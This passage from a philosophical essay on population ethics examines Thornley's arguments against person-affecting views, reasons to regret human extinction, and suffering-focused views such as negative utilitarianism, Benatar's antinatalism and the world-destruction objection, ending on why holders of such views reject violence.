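Thomas's theory is one of many, and a defender of the asymmetry can replace it if it fails. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, a working paper from 2024, tries to refute all person-affecting views together. His argument against narrow views adds an option to the choice between Amy and Bobby, a case he calls Expanded Non-Identity:

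| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | does not exist |
| Bobby alone | does not exist | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

On a narrow view, we may create Amy alone when the only alternative is to create Bobby alone. Thornley asks what we may do when we can also create both, and he finds every answer implausible.

If we may still create Amy alone, we may do so even though creating both Amy and Bobby would be better for Amy, add another good life and leave the two equally well off. A defender of this view can say that creating both harms Bobby, who could have had a welfare of 100. Thornley replies that this is a reason to create Bobby alone, not a reason to choose an outcome in which Bobby doesn't exist.

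If we may create both Amy and Bobby, we may lower Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 so that we can create Amy with a welfare of 10. Even the total view forbids this, because total welfare would fall from 100 to 20. Bobby need not have existed, but he exists in both outcomes being compared, and person-affecting views are supposed to give weight to a particular person ending up worse off.

The remaining answer is that we must create Bobby alone. In that case, creating Amy alone was permissible before but has become wrong because we added an option that it would be wrong to choose. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie when offered apple or blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard there was also cherry.

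This last answer seems to be the defender's best. On McDermott's Harm Minimization View, creating Amy alone involves 9 units of harm when she could have had a welfare of 10, creating both involves 90 units of harm to Bobby, and creating Bobby alone involves none. Choosing apple pie harms nobody when cherry becomes available, so harm can't explain Morgenbesser's change of mind. The drawback is that it becomes wrong to create Amy at all because she could have had a better life.

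Thornley adds a harder case for the harm-minimizing view. Suppose we can have either no children or twins with welfare levels of 99 and 100, and we decide which twin gets 100. Either way, one twin is harmed by one unit, so minimizing harm requires us to have no children. A defender could answer with Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. The twins' 199 units of welfare might justify one unit of harm, while Amy's single unit would not justify 9. This revised view no longer purely minimizes harm, but it keeps the central claim that we are permitted not to create happy people.

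### Thornley's dilemma: wide views

Wide views avoid this difficulty because they already require us to create Bobby rather than Amy. In Thornley's argument against them, Two-Shot Non-Identity, we first make an irreversible decision about whether to create Amy at welfare level 1, and later decide whether to create Bobby at level 100. Any person-affecting view permits either option in each decision taken by itself. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, the result is the same as if we had chosen Amy over Bobby, which wide views forbid.

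Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby from existing. Suppose a wide view allows us to pull one and then the other. If somebody ties the levers together, so that we must pull both or neither, pulling them becomes wrong on that view, but it's hard to see why tying them together should matter.

Suppose instead that it is always wrong to have Amy and later decline to have Bobby. A parent who had Amy decades ago must then have Bobby now, although she would otherwise be free not to. More strangely, a friend who once declined to have a child with an even better life is not permitted to have a child with a wonderful life today. Bobby's life is the same whatever his parent did years ago, and creating him can't be for Amy's sake, because Amy already exists. In a revised abstract, Thornley (2024) describes the problem for wide views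 as a trilemma too.

Thornley credits the philosopher Olle Risberg with the reply that tying the levers together might matter because it removes the options of creating both people and creating neither. Thornley responds with a case involving four buttons, which create Amy alone, Bobby alone, both or neither. All the options are now available, so Risberg's explanation implies that we may create Amy alone, which someone with a wide view would hardly want to accept.

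A defender can do better by judging whole plans. On this approach, any plan that ends with Amy alone is wrong as long as we could still bring about Bobby alone. It is therefore wrong to plan to pull both levers, whether or not they are tied, or to press the button for Amy alone. Once Amy exists, Bobby alone is no longer possible, so a parent who never planned to end up with Amy alone may decline to have Bobby. Past choices matter here because they determine which outcomes we can still reach.

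This reply implies that two people can perform the same two acts, one wrongly and one not, because only one of them planned to perform both. Thornley doubts that intentions ever affect what is permissible, but many people would disagree, and the reply seems easier to accept than a duty to have happy children. However, if the person who planned to pull both levers is free to pull the second once she has pulled the first, it is unclear when she acts wrongly.

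### Splitting a person in two

Thornley's other argument is against the idea that extra people matter less. It uses Parfit's thought experiment in which surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. Anna can live an ordinary life or split into Lefty and Righty, who would both remember her life and continue her stream of consciousness.

| | Anna before any split | Lefty | Righty |
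|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | – | – |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

If Lefty and Righty count as extra people, a hard view forbids split A because Anna loses 10 units. But split A seems better for Anna. If only Lefty survived the operation, Anna would have a wonderful life ahead of her, and it's hard to see how Righty's survival could make her worse off.

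If Lefty and Righty each count at half weight, split A is allowed but split C is still forbidden, because it comes to 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, less than the 80 Anna would get with no split. Thornley argues that split C is also better for Anna than no split. With Lefty alone, split B would give her 100 instead of 80, and adding Righty shouldn't make split B worse for her. Split C has a higher total than split B and divides it more equally.

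If Lefty and Righty instead count in full, new branches of a life add value in the way that new people do on the total view. Enough branches that are barely worth living would then outweigh the wonderful lives that people could have had without splitting. Thornley also imagines people who reproduce by splitting every 70 years, with 10^17 good branches to come if humanity survives. Eight billion people would have to make their own lives barely worth living for a chance of about 8 in 100 million of securing that future. (Thornley's figure is 8 in 10 million, but his numbers give one ten times smaller.)

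A defender can deny that these results are as bad as the ones they resemble. When Anna splits, she gains a further life, while nobody gains in that way when we create a stranger. Thornley admits that he has no further arguments about the sacrifice and that the difference just doesn't impress him. But person-affecting views have always held that it matters whether anyone benefits.

Thornley has a better reply in cases where we could either give Anna an extra branch or relieve another person's suffering. Counting branches in full and adding up welfare can require us to choose the extra branch. A defender could avoid this by giving priority to people who are badly off. But the same priority could keep the total view from requiring us to create happy people while others suffer, so person-affecting views would lose that advantage. This seems the weaker of Thornley's two arguments because, unlike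 the non-identity dilemma, it rests on disputed claims about what matters when surgery divides a person.

### Extinction without neutrality

If the dilemma succeeds, we are required, other things equal, to create people who would have good lives. The good lives that extinction would rule out then give us a reason to prevent it, in addition to the interests of people alive now. Thornley illustrates what could follow with a donation of $4,500. A malaria charity might use it to save a child who goes on to live another 70 years. A group working against nuclear war might use it to raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in 10^16. If survival would lead to 10^17 good lives of 70 years each, that increase adds 700 years of good life in expectation.

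Thornley himself says that rejecting person-affecting views doesn't commit us to the second donation. A duty that holds when nobody has to give anything up doesn't settle how much present people should sacrifice. The 700-year figure also depends on counting every added good life in full, which variable value theories and critical-level views reject.

In *It's Good To Create Happy People*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) moves more quickly from the claim that creating a happy person is good to the conclusion that securing a future with perhaps 10^52 people is a key priority. That step requires the total view or something close to it, which Thornley's arguments don't establish even if they refute every person-affecting view.

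## Reasons to regret extinction other than the loss of happy lives

Someone who sees no loss in happy people never existing can still think human extinction would be terrible. The most obvious reason is that a catastrophe would kill everyone alive. Philosophers have also offered reasons concerning the last generations, the value of humanity itself, or its past and its place in the universe. Whether a failure to settle space would also be a loss depends on whether these reasons support having a great many people or only humanity's survival.

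### What people could object to

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four things that might make extinction wrong. Extinction would prevent millions of people from coming into existence, end rational life and civilization, bring pain or death to existing people, and involve various psychological traumas. She assesses these reasons using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a moral theory on which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Their objections must be about what the principle would do to a person, not about whether it makes the world better overall.

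On this basis, Finneron-Burns accepts only the last two reasons. People who never exist have no standpoint from which to object. The end of civilization is an impersonal loss, so it counts only through its effects on someone. A mathematician might be distressed that nobody will ever prove the theorems she cares about, but then only her distress counts, as a psychological harm.

How humanity ends therefore matters a great deal. If a gas painlessly killed everyone in their sleep, each victim would lose the rest of her life and could object to that. But if everyone freely decided not to have children and lived to old age, nobody would die early or have to give up a family they wanted, so humanity could end without anyone being wronged. The youngest might complain that they will grow old with nobody to look after them. But avoiding this would mean forcing other people to have children, and those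 people would probably have the stronger objection.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the assumption, which Finneron-Burns shares with Frick, that failing to exist cannot harm a merely possible person. If merely possible people can have claims, their number could matter even to a contractualist. If they can't, the reasons Finneron-Burns accepts don't support a larger population, and humanity would wrong nobody by choosing to stay on Earth.

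### Projects that need successors

The psychological harms may go beyond grief and loneliness. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, argues that much of what we do matters to us only because we expect other people to live after us. He asks his audience to imagine living a normal lifespan but knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Most of us would be dismayed, partly because people we love would die. To set those deaths aside, he turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years and the last generation is slowly dying out.

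Scheffler conjectures that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. Cancer research is the clearest example, because a cure may be decades away and most of its value lies in helping people over a long period. He expects a similar loss of confidence in political reform, traditions and art made for a future audience. He thinks even reading a novel or eating a good meal might lose some of its appeal, although relief from severe pain, and probably friendship, would still matter.

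People might despair only because they had expected humanity to go on. Scheffler doubts this, since people who had always known they were the last generation might never have gained confidence in the value of their activities. People might also fear an old age without doctors or carers, but he replies that they would still find the situation catastrophic if robots could meet all their needs. Both replies are plausible but rest on intuition, and he acknowledges that all these reactions are speculation. Harry Frankfurt, who commented on Scheffler's lectures, thought that we could still value whatever we value for its own sake after learning that humanity would end. People might also replace their long-term projects with shorter ones.

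If nobody saw extinction coming, nobody would lose confidence in the value of their activities. Scheffler therefore distinguishes how much our activities matter to us from how much they are really worth. If their worth depends on there being later generations, extinction makes a researcher's last ten years of work on a cure less valuable, even if she never knew it was coming. Scheffler finds this convincing for projects with a distant goal but is less sure about intellectual work in general.

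None of this requires humanity to last forever. Scheffler recalls a scene from *Annie Hall* in which a nine-year-old refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The excuse is funny because the end is billions of years away. According to Scheffler, we only need humanity to survive for a "healthy and indefinitely long period after our own deaths". This doesn't require a vast population either, since a cancer researcher needs future patients but doesn't need people to settle other star systems.

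This also limits how strongly Scheffler's argument can favour a very long future. Some generation has to be the last, and its projects will suffer whether it lives in 200 years or in 200 million. Scheffler cites James Lenman, who argues that since humans will eventually die out, it makes no difference from an impersonal perspective whether this happens sooner or later. Lenman allows that each generation has reasons of its own to want it to happen later. Toby Handfield likewise argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of its final few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening extinction, which could leave our descendants with a tragic conflict of duties.

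### Preserving humanity for its own sake

Frick (2017) defends a reason to regret extinction that doesn't depend on anyone's projects. In *On the survival of humanity*, he argues that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to sustain it into the future rather than to maximize the number of happy lives. As Mogensen explains the argument, humanity has this value because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and recognizing something's value involves caring whether it continues to exist.

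Someone who values Welsh wants people to go on speaking it, but she need not want as many speakers as possible. Mogensen thinks a similar attitude explains why most people want humanity to continue indefinitely but have no wish to maximize the number of people alive at any one time. The total view has trouble explaining this, because on that view a billion extra good lives add the same value whether people live them now or later.

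It is less clear exactly what we should preserve. Finneron-Burns (2024) points out in *'Humanity'* that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many different ways. If it means our capacities, another species with the same capacities might replace us without humanity being lost, but if it means our species, even a wiser successor would be no substitute. Scheffler suspects that a new species of nonhuman persons would give us some consolation, but that few of us would find this just as good as human survival.

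In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) offers a reason to resist such a replacement. He defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something of greater value. Someone with this bias might refuse to paint over a fine picture to make a slightly better one. Cohen says we can value a thing for more than the amount of value in it, either as the particular thing it is or because of its special relation to us. We could value humanity in either way, and neither gives us a reason to create more people.

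A conservative might even object to some kinds of expansion. Mogensen suggests that if we want to conserve humanity, it is natural to require that our descendants resemble us in mind and body. Some of the posthuman beings who might one day fill the galaxy could fail to meet that requirement. Their success would then look much like our extinction, however good their lives were.

Cohen thought that his view was incompatible with always bringing about the best outcome. Mogensen disagrees, because a ranking of outcomes could give weight to how long valuable things last. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) similarly notes that many of Cohen's examples can be explained if historical significance gives things final value. It also grants that the reasons to preserve such things may seem stronger than the reasons to create them. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified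 Attachment*, instead gives a psychological explanation, that we become attached to things that are part of our lives and find losing them painful. That explanation works better for a slow decline of humanity than for a sudden end, after which nobody would be left to feel the loss.

### Does humanity deserve to be preserved?

Mogensen finds that conservatism supports human survival less strongly than its defenders claim. One difficulty is that greedy neutrality could cancel out the final value of humanity along with other goods. A conservative who accepts neutrality could still say that we have a reason to preserve humanity, but she would need to explain why that reason should guide us if neither survival nor extinction is better. Finneron-Burns avoids this difficulty because a victim's objection to being killed doesn't depend on how we rank the outcomes.

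Mogensen also doubts that conservatism could justify preserving humanity if its future contained so much suffering that the total view favoured extinction. Cohen meant his conservative attitude to apply to things that are valuable on the whole, which rules out unjust institutions even if they have some good features. Mogensen argues that a future that bad would be strong evidence that humanity isn't valuable on the whole either. This is persuasive if people cause the suffering through cruelty or indifference, but less so if they are its victims. A long and painful plague, for example, would make humanity's future worse without making humanity less worth preserving.

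The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended. Mogensen suggests he can plausibly be read as saying that it is no longer fitting to care about humanity in the way we might care about the Grand Canyon or a great painting.

Human damage to other species raises a similar doubt. Mogensen cites research finding that mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been dying out over the last 500 years at least as fast as species did in the five great mass extinctions. If this continues, the losses could reach the scale of those extinctions within 300 years. New species may eventually replace the lost ones in number, but a conservative cares about the species that exist now. This is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks species and ecosystems have value of their own. Still, someone who values both humanity and other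 species has reason to want humans to stop the destruction before wanting them to go extinct.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against views that add a value of humanity itself to the value of future people's welfare, because the two values will inevitably conflict. Suppose that humanity could survive only if every future person had a life slightly worse than no life at all. Frick's reason to preserve humanity would favour creating these people, while the procreative asymmetry would forbid it. A defender could say that humanity's value is outweighed in such a case, but would then have to say how much misery it can outweigh.

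### The past and the universe

In *The Precipice*, Ord gives several reasons to protect humanity besides the happiness of future people, including what we owe to past generations. He draws on the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. We inherited our languages, crops, medicine and institutions from people we can't repay, but we can pass on what they gave us. If humanity ended with us, we would also leave their work unfinished. This argument will not convince anyone who doubts that we can owe the dead anything. Even if we do owe them this, we need heirs to fulfil the obligation, but it does not obviously grow with the number of heirs we could have.

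Ord's appeal to humanity's place in the universe is harder to limit in this way. If there is no other intelligent life, our extinction might leave the universe with nobody who can understand it or act for moral reasons. That would be a reason to preserve one civilization, wherever it lived. But Ord also suggests that if we are the only moral agents who will ever exist, we alone are responsible for the history of the universe and for steering it towards what is good. A civilization that never left Earth could understand distant galaxies but do very little for them. On this view, staying on Earth might waste an opportunity even if empty planets are no loss to the people who could have lived there.

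Scientific and artistic achievement could also give us a reason to expand. Mogensen notes that Ord's talk of a "vast and glorious" potential appeals to such achievement as well as to happiness. If every good poem or proof adds value, however many there already are, a larger population would be better in much the same way as on the total view. But if only the greatest achievements matter, a larger population helps much less. If the quality of each person's best work follows a bell curve, the best of 10^16 people would be about 8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10^32 people about 12. Multiplying the population by 10^16 would therefore increase the best work's distance above the mean by only about half. Mogensen thinks it more plausible to average such achievements than to add them up, and that averaging could favour a short, brilliant history over a long and comfortable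 one.

### A small civilization that lasts

Suppose humanity lives well on Earth for another billion years, with no more than a billion people alive at a time. Scheffler's researchers have successors, the capacities Frick values survive, and the work of past generations continues. Nobody has to die early or suffer to bring this about. By these standards, never settling space is not a catastrophe. A much smaller population might also be enough, if it could sustain the sciences, arts and institutions that people want to pass on. A few thousand people living at subsistence level would keep the species alive but lose much of what makes its survival seem worthwhile.

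However, humanity may eventually have to leave Earth to last as long as possible. Mogensen reports that the brightening sun will boil away the oceans in one to two billion years, so anyone who wants humanity to continue beyond that has a reason to move at least some people elsewhere. Settlements on other worlds could also protect humanity from a disaster on Earth long before then. But a few secure settlements would be enough for this purpose, and filling the rest of the galaxy would matter only if it made humanity even safer.

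## Suffering-focused ethics and the value of an empty universe

The reasons for wanting humanity to survive do not settle how much suffering its survival would be worth. On the strictest suffering-focused views, no amount of happiness could justify that suffering, so a universe with nobody in it may be as good as any could be.

### How much suffering happiness can outweigh

Let H be the total happiness in an outcome and S the total suffering. An empty universe contains neither. On negative utilitarianism, the value of an outcome is

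V = −S.

An empty universe scores 0, the highest possible score, and any universe with some suffering scores less. Mogensen mentions a version in which more happiness is better when suffering is equal. A universe of pure happiness would then be better than an empty one, but adding a single headache would make it worse than the empty one.

On a lexical threshold view, happiness can outweigh mild suffering but not suffering beyond a certain depth. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, states the rule for whole lives. Some lives are so bad that, if we call them tortured,

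X is better than X + Y + one tortured life,

where X is any population and Y is any number of extra people with good lives. An empty universe is therefore better than one with a trillion wonderful lives and one tortured life. The rule is silent about universes without tortured lives, and someone who accepts it can rank those by total welfare.

On a weighted view, happiness can outweigh any suffering, but at a poor exchange rate:

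V = H − k × S, with k greater than 1.

An empty universe is better than a populated one only if H is less than k × S. With k at 5, and with total welfare deciding cases below the threshold, the three rules compare these futures with an empty universe as follows:

| Future | Negative utilitarianism | Lexical threshold view | Weighted view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion very happy people, one brief toothache | worse | better | better |
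| A billion very happy people, one tortured life | worse | worse | better |
| Three units of happiness for each unit of mild suffering | worse | better | worse |

Some suffering-focused views don't fit these formulas. *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) includes the psychologist Richard Ryder, who refuses to add up suffering across individuals and gives priority to whoever suffers most. Negative utilitarians do add it up, so they have to accept that enough toothaches are worse than one case of torture. The paper also includes the philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson, who proposed an absolute prohibition on benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable when this would result in someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. His rule limits what we may do, but it doesn't imply that an empty universe would be better.

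### Why suffering might come first

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure" and that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering for all. Read literally, this is negative utilitarianism, although Mogensen notes that Popper later disowned that reading. Mogensen reports that few philosophers today take negative utilitarianism seriously, but he finds something compelling in the idea behind it, that suffering calls for a response in a way that a mere lack of pleasure does not.

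In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) defends the priority of suffering by arguing, among other things, that happiness can be understood as the absence of suffering and that it is wrong to create happiness when doing so causes suffering. In their joint introduction, Knutsson and Vinding appeal to urgency. If one person is starving and another has no problems but could enjoy more intense pleasure, only the first needs help urgently. We speak of emergencies when people face suffering or other serious harm, never merely because someone could be happier.

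Proponents of suffering-focused ethics also appeal to the victims' own judgment. A person in agony may think that no benefit to anyone could make up for it, and an animal or a person in extreme distress may be unable to form a view. Either way, the victim has not agreed to suffer for the sake of such benefits. Proponents add that failing to create a happy person leaves no victim, a point familiar from the procreative asymmetry.

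The point about urgency is a good reason to help the starving person first, but prioritarians would also help her first, because she is worse off. It doesn't show that happiness has no value, or that a billion happy lives could never outweigh one terrible one. The appeal to victims goes further, because it concerns whether anyone may accept such a trade on the victim's behalf. But a victim who judges that nothing could compensate for her pain may be reliably reporting how bad it is without settling how it compares with everything else.

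A more radical defence is that happiness is not the opposite of suffering. Gloor (2017), in *Tranquilism*, draws on Buddhism and Epicurus to argue that an experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for it to change. Cravings here include thirst, boredom, wanting a headache to end and longing for a cigarette. Intense pleasure removes cravings by crowding them out of our attention, but meditation or absorbing work can remove them equally well, so on this view all these states are equally good.

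Gloor asks us to imagine lying half-asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning. We could have the most intense pleasure of our lives if we got up and walked through the cold for a minute, but we would not remember it. We might go because we have made pleasure one of our goals, or because imagining it has given us a craving. If neither applies, Gloor thinks staying in bed would be perfectly fine.

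A hedonist can agree that staying in bed is fine and still think that the pleasure would have been better. Gloor grants that the facts about motivation don't decide between these interpretations and that people's introspection may differ. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) reports that he has never noticed having an experience above neutral, and that even major accomplishments mostly brought him relief. Other people say they have such experiences. He comes to see this as a disagreement about how to classify experiences, and is unsure what more can be said about it.

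If an untroubled experience is as good as any experience can be, unconsciousness is no worse than bliss, because an unconscious person has no cravings. Gloor concludes that not being born cannot be a problem for anyone and that creating happy beings is never valuable in itself. Judged by experiences alone, an empty world is better than one with many happy beings and a few who suffer. But he doesn't offer tranquilism as a complete moral theory. The goals of people who already exist may matter too, and they could override this verdict when the question is whether to end a population rather than start one.

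### Whether missing value is a disaster

On these views, nothing bad happens when a lifeless planet stays lifeless, so it is odd to call a galaxy without people a catastrophe. Knutsson (2025) argues in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (*Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*) that a failure to create positive value can't be a disaster, since a disaster is something very bad and a risk involves something unwanted.

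People who accept the total view will reply that losing a great good can be as serious as suffering a great harm. Knutsson therefore adds an argument that doesn't depend on his definition of a disaster. It concerns what he calls pure benefits, which don't reduce anything bad. We may drive a little less carefully than usual, slightly increasing the risk to pedestrians, to rush an injured person to hospital and spare her chronic pain, but not just to intensify someone's pleasure. Creating happy people in the far future is at best a pure benefit, and trying to create them may expose others to a risk of extreme suffering.

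The people at risk would also not be the ones who benefit. A good long-term future and a terrible one would probably contain different individuals, so the victims of the terrible one never had a chance of living in the good one, and they can't consent to the risk. This makes the non-identity problem an argument against expansion. It makes no difference on Thomas's principles for risk, but many people think it matters whether the person who bears a risk could have gained from it.

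Knutsson treats the deaths in an extinction like any other deaths. He thinks ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die, and he sees no further loss in the end of the species. He accepts measures to prevent extinction or create positive value, as long as they also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least don't increase it. Preventing major wars would qualify.

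His argument supports caution more strongly than it supports his claim about lifeless planets. A person could think that happy lives have great value and still refuse to gamble with other people's extreme suffering to create them. The same concern about consent applies to ordinary parents, who can't ask their child whether she accepts the risk of a terrible life. They can at least say that the child who faces the risk also stands to gain.

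### From two plausible premises to a threshold

Mogensen shows that one lexical threshold view follows from five assumptions, each of which has some appeal, so such views merit a reply even though they may look too extreme to need one. He calls a life "mildly bad" if it is almost, but not quite, worth living.

1. Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
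2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Separability: adding the same unaffected people to two populations doesn't change how they rank.
4. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of mildly bad lives.
5. For any group of good lives, adding it together with enough bad lives makes things worse, even if the bad lives are only mildly bad.

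Suppose the number in the fourth assumption is ten billion. Mogensen first shows that even one tortured life must then be worse than any number of mildly bad lives. If it were not, one tortured life would be at least as good as some number of mildly bad ones, say a million. By separability, we can add a tortured life to both sides, so two tortured lives are at least as good as one tortured life plus a million mildly bad ones. We can also add a million mildly bad lives to both sides of the first comparison, so that mixture is at least as good as two million mildly bad lives. By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as two million mildly bad ones. If we repeat these steps, we find that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as 10^16 mildly bad ones, which contradicts the fourth assumption. The same argument works for any number in place of a million.

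By the fifth assumption, adding any group of good lives, however large and happy, would make things worse if enough mildly bad lives were added with it. Replacing those mildly bad lives with one tortured life would make the outcome worse still. So no number of good lives can make up for adding a single tortured one.

A long future will almost certainly include at least one tortured life, so it seems to follow that it would be better if nobody ever came into existence again. Mogensen explores this conclusion without endorsing it. He points out that we could set the threshold at a depth of suffering that perhaps nobody will ever reach. The view also ranks outcomes without determining what we should do, so we might still have reasons to preserve humanity of the kind Scheffler or Frick describes.

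Some philosophers find the conclusion plausible in its own right. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery, and a few citizens leave when they learn of it. Jamie Mayerfeld appeals to a similar case. Mogensen thinks that we object to what the citizens do to the child. He imagines instead that she lives in a distant country and that the city doesn't profit from her suffering, but that rescuing her would destroy the city. He then no longer feels that the city's happiness is too small to justify leaving her to suffer. Mayerfeld's reaction stays the same when the case is changed in a similar way, so the example doesn't settle much.

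Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up an assumption. Mogensen can't take giving up transitivity seriously. If we give up separability, whether we should have children could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, as it can on the average view. Giving up completeness is more plausible but helps little, because the argument still shows that some fixed number of tortured lives outweighs any number of good ones. If that number is ten billion and we expect 10^28 future people, an estimate Mogensen cites, the good lives can outweigh the tortured ones only if fewer than one life in 10^18 is tortured.

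The total view conflicts with the fourth assumption. If a tortured life has a welfare of −1,000 and a mildly bad one −1, ten billion tortured lives add up to −10^13, and more than 10^13 mildly bad lives are worse. Weighted views have the same implication because they also add lives up. This implication mirrors the repugnant conclusion, and many people find it just as hard to accept. Anyone who says instead that neither population is better than the other would still have to accept, given the other assumptions, that wiping out all sentient life would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, however good the other lives were.

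The remaining assumption, the fifth, is false on the version of the total view that gives higher goods priority over simple pleasures and pains. On that version, the best lives are so good that no number of mildly bad ones could outweigh them. The assumption also matters for the present. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants and 20 billion chickens alive at any one time. If such animals have mildly bad lives and the fifth assumption is true, their suffering could easily outweigh everything good in human life.

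The argument is not much of a threat to someone who accepts the total view, because she already accepts conclusions like the denial of the fourth assumption. It is a bigger threat to people who reject the repugnant conclusion and its mirror image because they refuse to let many small amounts of welfare outweigh a few extreme ones.

### Benatar's argument that existence is always a harm

David Benatar argues that even a very happy life is worse for the person who lives it than never existing. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody exists who is deprived of it. A person who comes into existence therefore suffers pains that it would have been good to avoid, while her pleasures are no advantage over never existing. Since every actual life contains some pain, Benatar concludes that it would be better if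 there were no more people, or any other conscious life.

Mogensen sets aside the question of whether Benatar is right about pain and pleasure and asks whether the conclusion follows. He considers a person who might live for two periods:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Cleo never exists | – | – |
| Mixed life | 5 | −1 |
| Painless life | 1 | 1 |

In the painless life, Cleo feels a mild pleasure throughout and never suffers. Benatar says we should be indifferent between such a life and never existing, so the painless life is no worse for her than never existing. But the mixed life seems better for her than the painless one, since she gains four units in the first period and loses two in the second. If it is better, it can't be worse for her than never existing, even though it contains pain.

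Benatar's inference relies on the decomposition principle, just as Holtug's argument for extinction did. To save it, he would apparently have to deny that it can ever be better for someone to go through some pain for the sake of greater happiness at another time. People accept such trades whenever they train for a race or have a tooth filled to enjoy their food again. (A tranquilist could say that they are really avoiding later cravings, but Benatar's argument was supposed to work for people who think pleasure is good.)

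This objection doesn't affect another of Benatar's arguments, that human life is "quite awful", as Knutsson quotes him, and that people judge their own lives too favourably. In one international survey that Mogensen cites, about 84 percent of respondents described themselves as very or quite happy. Benatar would call this bias, and he may be partly right. But the bias would have to be very large for this result to support the view that most lives are bad.

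### The world-destruction objection

The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would make it right to kill everyone. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it in 1955 against his own view, on which no good can counterbalance certain evils. R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. He imagined a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone would suffer at least a little if they went on living, so a ruler who wanted to minimize suffering would have to use the weapon.

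The objection is to negative utilitarianism as a theory of right action, on which an act is right if and only if no available alternative would lead to less suffering. The objection is strongest when life is going well. If the world had become a paradise in which people occasionally had a mild headache, it would still be right on this theory to kill them all painlessly, even if every one of them wanted to live.

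Mogensen points out a gap in Smart's argument. Killing all humans minimizes human suffering, but other animals suffer too. Without people, more wild animals might lead painful lives, with nobody to help them. Smart needed a weapon that would end all sentient life, and he came close to saying so when he described its user as a saviour of the animals as well. With that correction the argument works, but it no longer shows that a negative utilitarian should welcome the extinction of humanity alone.

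Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness minus suffering, face cases that are at least as bad. Suppose that somebody could painlessly kill everyone on Earth and replace them with different beings, and that these are the only two options:

| | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present population continues | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
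| Everyone is replaced | 2,000 | 900 | 1,100 |

A traditional utilitarian has to carry out the replacement. A negative utilitarian has to refuse, because it would increase suffering ninefold. Knutsson also describes a paradise without any suffering, whose inhabitants someone could kill and replace with slightly happier beings. Traditional utilitarianism requires this too. (Negative utilitarianism would permit it, since there is no suffering either way, but would not require it.)

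Knutsson thinks the killing that negative utilitarians would have to endorse is less objectionable than killing to make room for someone happier. We don't accept the second kind, but we sometimes accept killing to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots a person who is about to murder others. The comparison only partly helps him, because the people in Smart's example threaten nobody. Their case also differs from that of an injured animal that a vet puts down for its own sake, since most of them want to live.

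Knutsson claims only that elimination arguments give us no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, and his parallel cases support that. The cases don't help negative utilitarianism against theories on which people have a right not to be killed. They also don't answer a second objection, which doesn't involve killing. The philosopher Thomas Hurka imagines a choice between creating nothing and creating a world in which billions of people are ecstatically happy and one person has a brief toothache. Negative utilitarians have to choose to create nothing, which Hurka calls absurd.

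Knutsson and Vinding answer that our judgments about such cases may be biased, that rival theories have worse implications, and that real attempts to create happy populations would carry serious risks and use resources that could relieve extreme suffering. The last point is true, but it changes the example, because Hurka stipulates that the only harm is a toothache. The most direct reply is that ecstasy has no positive value, as Knutsson believes. People who can't accept this can still hold a threshold or weighted view, and on either view, creating Hurka's happy world would be an improvement.

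### Why holders of these views reject violence

People who put suffering first have several reasons not to attempt anything like what Smart imagined. The result is uncertain because, as Knutsson notes, creatures that suffer could evolve again even if all sentient life on Earth ended. Surviving humans might also prevent suffering that nobody else would, although some people expect humanity to spread suffering through space instead.

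Another reason is that people who hope to reduce suffering need others to work with them, and almost everyone wants humanity to continue. They can achieve more by compromising and respecting what others value than by threatening it. Similarly, someone prepared to kill for the greater good would probably do more harm than good over her life, so even a strict negative utilitarian should want to be the kind of person who would never consider killing.

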